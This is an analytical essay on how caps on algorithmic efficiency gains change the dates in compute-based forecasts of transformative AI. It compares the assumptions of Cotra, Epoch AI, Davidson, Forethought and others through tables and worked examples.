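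The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest that began in 2024, shows how gains shrink as the easy improvements run out. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips as quickly as possible. The early records in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) fell from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes in nine steps, four of which cut the time by at least a fifth. The record later fell to 96.8 seconds. According to *Aster* (2026), the three improvements that AI systems have contributed saved 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%.

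METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Halving the time takes about 69 such steps, which would cost some $170,000 at that price and more if the price rose. Returns are therefore diminishing steeply for hobbyists, but the sum is trivial for a large developer. Because the contest measures time, some records came from faster software rather than fewer FLOP. Still, the speedrun has produced methods that work elsewhere, such as Muon, which was used to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model.

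Efficiency can also improve steadily while returns to research fall, if developers keep increasing their research input. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies have grown by about 2.4× a year while efficiency has improved by 2.5× a year. Each doubling of research input has therefore produced roughly one doubling of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.5 doublings. If hiring slowed and AI did not make up the difference, progress would slow even if efficiency were far from any cap.

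Compute may matter more than staff, because the largest past gains needed large runs to show their value. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports experiments that added several improvements to a small version of GPT-2. The improvements that work at any scale saved a combined 3.5×. The Transformer and its relatives saved 10–50× or more, but only in large runs, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to innovations that need large runs. Some of these look useless or harmful in small tests, so a developer without the compute to test them at scale might discard them.

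Tom Davidson has replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed although few groups can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson agrees but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of the best chips. DeepSeek gives some support to each side. It trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B, so limited hardware did not prevent large savings. However, its most valuable techniques work best in large models.

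Whether such gains continue therefore depends partly on how many chips developers can spare for experiments. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, while Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs is growing 5× a year. If both rates held, the largest runs' share of new chips would double each year, leaving less for the experiments that find the next improvement. Algorithmic progress could then stall well below any of the caps and recover once chip supply caught up. A fixed cap cannot represent such a stall, because the stall depends on the supply of compute and not on how good algorithms can become.

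## How the models compare and how far the dates move

The models are more similar than their dates suggest. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE get their compute requirement by the same method as Cotra's report, then add AI's effect on research. The models differ more in their long-run assumptions about algorithms.

| Model | How it counts algorithmic gains | Base year | Cap | Form of the cap | Source of the number | Does it bind before the forecast date? |
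|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Lowers the requirement | 2020 | 2 to 5 OOMs, one per hypothesis | Logistic curve | Her own judgement | Yes, for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution hypotheses |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Effective compute | 2022 in the formula, 2023 in the text | Median 5.2 OOMs, 80% interval 2.2 to 12 | Levels off just below the cap | Staff poll | Not at the median; in about a quarter of simulations by 2030 |
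| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model | Effective compute | 2020 in the report, 2022 in the interactive version | More than 6 or 7 OOMs, judging by the model's output | Returns to research fall steadily to zero | Davidson's parameters | No, but it slows progress earlier |
| GATE | Effective compute | Start of the simulation | Set by the user | Upper bound on efficiency | The user | Depends on the setting |
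| Forethought | Effective compute on fixed chips | Arrival of AI that automates AI research | 6 to 16 OOMs | Returns to research fall steadily to zero | Comparison with human learning | No, because it applies only after that date |
| AI Futures Project | Effective compute | Not needed | None on software, but a limit on research taste | Taste levels off | Not given in OOMs | Rarely matters |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Effective compute | Not needed | None | Progress slows when compute does | Not applicable | Not applicable |
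| Kwa's simpler model | Effective compute | January 2026 | None | Each gain is harder than the last | Not applicable | Not applicable |

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on hardware's role in AI timeline forecasts, Cotra models prices, spending and algorithms as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and then flatten out at a cap.

Only Cotra and Epoch AI give a numerical cap that could delay the arrival of transformative AI. Forethought's cap concerns what happens after AI has taken over AI research.

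Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy represents every kind of algorithmic progress as more effective compute per FLOP, so a single cap covers better data, new architectures and better training methods.

### Moving the caps to one base year

To move a cap to a later base year, a forecaster subtracts the progress made in the meantime. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* reports a 170-fold saving since GPT-3, which is 2.2 OOMs between 2020 and 2024, or about 0.56 a year. The next table uses that rate and assumes that AI can automate AI research from 2030.

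| Cap | Original base year | OOMs from the original base year | OOMs from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses | 2020 | 2 | Already exceeded by 0.2 |
| Cotra, evolution hypothesis | 2020 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, median | 2022 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Forethought, median | 2030 | 11 | 14 |

Cotra's largest cap and Epoch AI's median cap look almost identical in their original units, but when both are measured from 2024, Epoch AI's allows about 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more improvement. Forethought's cap rises when measured from 2024 because its original figure excludes all progress before 2030.

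The result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Cotra's own rate for the evolution hypothesis, a halving every two years, algorithms would have used up only 0.6 OOMs by 2024, leaving 4.4. The measured rate is better because the aim is to subtract actual rather than expected progress, although it comes from matching a known and fairly weak model.

The requirement and the cap have to be measured from the same date. Suppose that at the start of 2020 the requirement is 12 OOMs above the largest training run and the cap is 5 OOMs. By 2024 physical compute has grown by 2.2 OOMs and algorithms have improved by 2.2, so the remaining gap is 7.5 OOMs and algorithms can supply only another 2.8. Physical compute must supply the other 4.8 (figures are rounded). If it grows by only 1.4× a year after that, this takes until about 2057. A forecaster who updates the gap but leaves the cap at 5 OOMs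 gets 2041, more than fifteen years earlier, because they have counted four years of algorithmic progress twice.

Davidson's requirement has a similar but smaller ambiguity. The figure of 10³⁶ FLOP is based on 2020 algorithms in his report and on 2022 algorithms in the interactive version. At threefold progress a year, that two-year difference is a factor of nine, or nearly an OOM.

### When a cap binds

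Four quantities determine whether a cap changes a forecast date. G is the gap, in OOMs, between the requirement and the largest training run in the base year. Physical compute grows by p OOMs a year, algorithms improve by a OOMs a year, and C is the cap.

Without a cap, effective compute grows by a + p OOMs a year and closes the gap in

G / (a + p) years.

By then algorithms have contributed a share a/(a + p) of the gap. If the cap allows that much or more, it makes no difference. So the cap binds only if

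C < aG / (a + p).

If it does bind, algorithms stop improving after C/a years, and physical compute has to supply everything the cap does not. The date is then

(G − C) / p years

away. Subtracting one date from the other gives the delay, which is

(aG/(a + p) − C) / p years.

The bracket is the number of OOMs of algorithmic progress that the cap removes. Each one adds 1/p years, because physical compute has to supply it instead. That is 1.8 years per OOM if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 6.8 years if it grows 1.4-fold.

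The formula assumes a hard stop, constant rates, and physical compute that can keep growing, but that growth is also limited. If physical compute can grow by at most H OOMs, the training run never becomes affordable when G is larger than C + H. This happens to Cotra's evolution hypothesis before 2100.

Forethought estimates far higher physical limits, allowing about 6 OOMs for better chips and about 5 for making more of them, using energy captured on Earth. It reaches the second figure by assuming that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1–0.3%, could rise a hundredfold and that solar power could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. With 11 OOMs from hardware, a gap of 12 can be closed under any cap on algorithmic improvement of at least 1 OOM. The dates therefore depend much less on the hardware limits than on how quickly developers approach them.

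### A common example

To compare the caps on equal terms, suppose the gap is 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and algorithms improve threefold, or 0.48 OOMs, a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in Cotra's forecast at roughly 12 OOMs, which is also the gap between the training runs of 2022 and Davidson's requirement. The rate of improvement is close to the three well-known estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

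Physical compute grows at one of two rates. In the fast case it grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 OOMs, the rate in Crox's comparison. This is still similar to current growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put compute spending growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, though spending is not quite the same as FLOP.

The slow case, 1.4-fold a year or 0.15 OOMs, comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about what happens once developers can no longer raise their spending. Compute would then grow only as fast as the amount a dollar buys. On the post's figures, the compute used in training runs grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

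| Cap | Fast growth in compute | Slow growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 19 years |
| 11 OOMs | 12 years | 19 years |
| 5 OOMs | 13 years | 48 years |
| 3 OOMs | 16 years | 62 years |
| 2 OOMs | 18 years | 68 years |

The figures use unrounded rates. A cap binds if it is below 5.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the fast case, or below 9.2 in the slow case, where algorithms have to contribute more of the total progress.

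A cap of 5 OOMs delays the forecast date by one year if compute keeps growing quickly and by nearly thirty if it doesn't. A forecaster who uses Epoch AI's median cap and one who uses none therefore disagree mostly about what happens when chip spending levels off.

With a gap of 4 OOMs and fast growth, none of these caps delays the training run. It becomes affordable in just under four years, when algorithmic progress has contributed only 1.8 OOMs, which is below even the lowest cap. In the slow case, the 2-OOM cap would delay the run from about six years to fourteen, but a cap of 3.1 OOMs or more would have no effect. This is why the cap plays little part in forecasts that expect transformative AI within a few years.

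The example also explains a criticism of the whole method. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, modest changes in the biological estimates can shift a forecast like Cotra's by decades. Raising the requirement by 3 OOMs adds about three years in the fast case without a cap, but about twenty in the slow case with a binding cap. The large shift comes from combining slow compute growth with algorithmic improvement that has reached its cap.

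A cap also makes the slow date more sensitive to small disagreements about hardware. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year in the long run, rather than 1.4-fold, because factories would keep producing more chips. That difference moves the slow date by little more than a year without a cap, but from 48 years away to 36 with a 5-OOM cap.

One-off savings also move the dates more in the slow case with a binding cap than in the fast case without one. Chip makers' profit margins might shrink once demand stops rising, and the post's writer estimated that removing those margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%. That is worth up to 0.4 OOMs, or nearly three years in the slow case if the cap binds and about five months in the fast case without a cap.

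### Fast growth now, slow growth later

Neither rate is likely to hold for the whole period. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier study that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Davidson's requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 6.7 OOMs. Improving threefold a year from 2020, they would have supplied 4.8 OOMs by 2030.

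If compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, the remaining 1.9 OOMs take about three years without a cap, and the date is 2033. With a cap of 5 OOMs from 2020, algorithms stop improving within months, physical compute has to reach 10³¹ FLOP by itself, and the date is about 2042. The cap adds about nine years, compared with 29 in the slow case above, because the fast years have already closed most of the gap.

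This calculation assumes algorithms still improve threefold a year after compute growth has slowed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker would object that experiments need compute too. If algorithms instead improve at 0.95 times the growth rate of physical compute, which is their long-run relationship, the example gives about 11 years in the fast case and 42 in the slow one, both without a cap.

Algorithms then supply 49% of the growth in effective compute however fast compute grows, so a cap binds only below 5.8 OOMs in both cases. With slow compute growth, a cap of 5 OOMs delays the date by six years instead of 29. It moves from 42 years away to 48, so most of the long wait comes from the slowdown in compute growth.

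Algorithmic progress would not slow immediately. Another reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of progress would take two or three years to halve. The fixed trend may be close enough for forecasts that end soon after a slowdown, but in forecasts that run for decades afterwards it overstates how much algorithms would improve without a cap, and so overstates the cap's effect.

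### Does the shape of the curve matter?

The common example uses a hard stop, but no model in the table does. This simplification matters little for Epoch AI's curve, which is almost a hard stop, or for Cotra's. In the fast case with a 5-OOM cap, replacing the hard stop with a logistic curve in the algorithmic multiple delays the date by less than a month.

Davidson's ceiling slows progress from the beginning. If research input grows at a steady rate, his formula gives a total gain after t years of

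C · (1 − exp(−at/C)) OOMs.

Under a hard stop, an 11-OOM cap has no effect on either date. If returns decline steadily towards the same cap, the fast date moves from 12 years to 13 and the slow date from 19 to 29. With a 5-OOM cap, the fast date is 13 years under a hard stop and 15 under declining returns. The slow date is 48 years in both cases, because by then algorithms have almost reached the cap either way.

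The shape of the curve therefore matters most when the cap is somewhat too high to bind. A forecaster can safely ignore a cap of 11 OOMs with Epoch AI's kind of curve, but with Davidson's, ignoring it makes the date wrong by ten years if compute grows slowly. How returns fall near the limits, a question Greenblatt raised about takeoff in GATE, also affects the dates of long forecasts.

The steady decline is a modeling assumption. Returns could instead stay high until software is close to the limit, or drop early and then level off. A forecaster who uses a distant cap should give dates for more than one pattern of decline.

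### Correcting the rate without the cap

When the cap binds, the forecast date is (G − C)/p, which does not depend on a. If algorithmic progress reaches the cap before the forecast date, reaching it sooner does not change that date. The next table keeps the 12-OOM gap and fast compute growth and varies only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress | Years to reach a 5-OOM cap | Forecast date without a cap | Forecast date with a 5-OOM cap |
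|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× a year | 34 | 17 years | 17 years |
| 3× a year | 10 | 12 years | 13 years |
| 10× a year | 5 | 8 years | 13 years |

If algorithms improve 1.4-fold a year, close to what Cotra expected, the cap doesn't affect the date. Raising the rate to 3-fold brings the date forward by more than four years, but raising it further to 10-fold makes no difference. All rates above pC/(G − C) OOMs a year, which is 0.40 here, or about 2.5-fold, give the same date.

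A forecaster who enters the tenfold figure from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* into a model with an old cap may conclude that faster progress hardly changes the date, when the cap kept the date from moving. The correction Alexander proposed for Cotra's forecast has this problem.

GPT-3's training run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In orders of magnitude, Cotra's caps cover 44% of the gap between that figure and the compute required under the lifetime hypothesis, and between 27% and 30% of the gap under each of the other five. At her slow rates, algorithms supplied between about a quarter and a third of the growth in effective compute, so the caps were close to binding. At growth rates of threefold for algorithms and 3.6-fold for physical compute, algorithms supply 46%, more than any of the caps covers, so all six bind.

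The delays range from under two months for the lifetime hypothesis to five and a half years for the evolution hypothesis. They would be much longer if compute growth slowed.

A forecaster who raises the rate of algorithmic progress need not raise the cap by the same proportion, because faster progress might mean that researchers are using up a fixed stock of improvements more quickly. But a cap chosen when progress looked slow is less justified once measured progress is three times as fast, and it needs a new argument if it determines the forecast date.

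### One cap or a spread of caps?

The next table applies Epoch AI's polled distribution of caps to the common example, to show how much the results change when a spread of caps replaces a single value. The cap is counted from the start, and every draw is treated as a hard stop.

| | Fast growth in compute | Slow growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws in which the cap binds | 54% | 81% |
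| Date with a single cap at the median (5.2 OOMs) | 12 years | 46 years |
| Middle 80% of dates across all draws | 12 to 18 years | 19 to 67 years |

In the fast case, a single cap is nearly good enough. However, a very low cap can delay the date by six years, while a high cap can't bring it forward beyond the uncapped 12 years. The average date over all draws is therefore 13.6 years, later than the date at the median cap.

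In the slow case, using a single cap is seriously misleading. Fixing the cap at 5.2 OOMs gives a zero chance of reaching the requirement within thirty years, whereas drawing it from the distribution gives about 28%, because more than a quarter of the draws allow the necessary 7.6 OOMs.

A distribution is also easier to update. Once measured progress passes a single cap, as it has passed Cotra's 2 OOMs, the forecaster has to come up with a new one. With a distribution, the forecaster can discard only the values that progress has exceeded. At threefold progress since 2022, that removes the lowest 6% of Epoch AI's caps and raises the median from 5.2 to 5.5 OOMs.

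One objection is that a smooth curve fitted to a poll can look like a measurement, so readers may trust the 28% more than the guess behind it. That is a reason to publish the poll's details alongside the curve, but a single number from the same poll would be no better founded.

The more serious objection is that Epoch AI draws the cap independently of the requirement, although the spread of caps should fit the other inputs. In the slow case with a gap of 16 OOMs, the date is 74 years away if the cap stays at 5.2 OOMs, but 62 years away if the cap grows in proportion to the gap, to 6.9 OOMs. If Cotra was right to give larger requirements larger caps, independent draws therefore put too much probability on very late dates.

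Epoch AI notes a related bias in its own model. Models that extrapolate trends can give wider distributions than models of the research process, and can overstate the likelihood of especially long timelines. Forecasters can reduce the problem by sampling the cap and the requirement jointly, and by letting algorithmic progress slow in simulations where compute growth slows. These changes are useful mainly in forecasts that allow a long slowdown, because the cap distribution matters little when compute grows quickly throughout.
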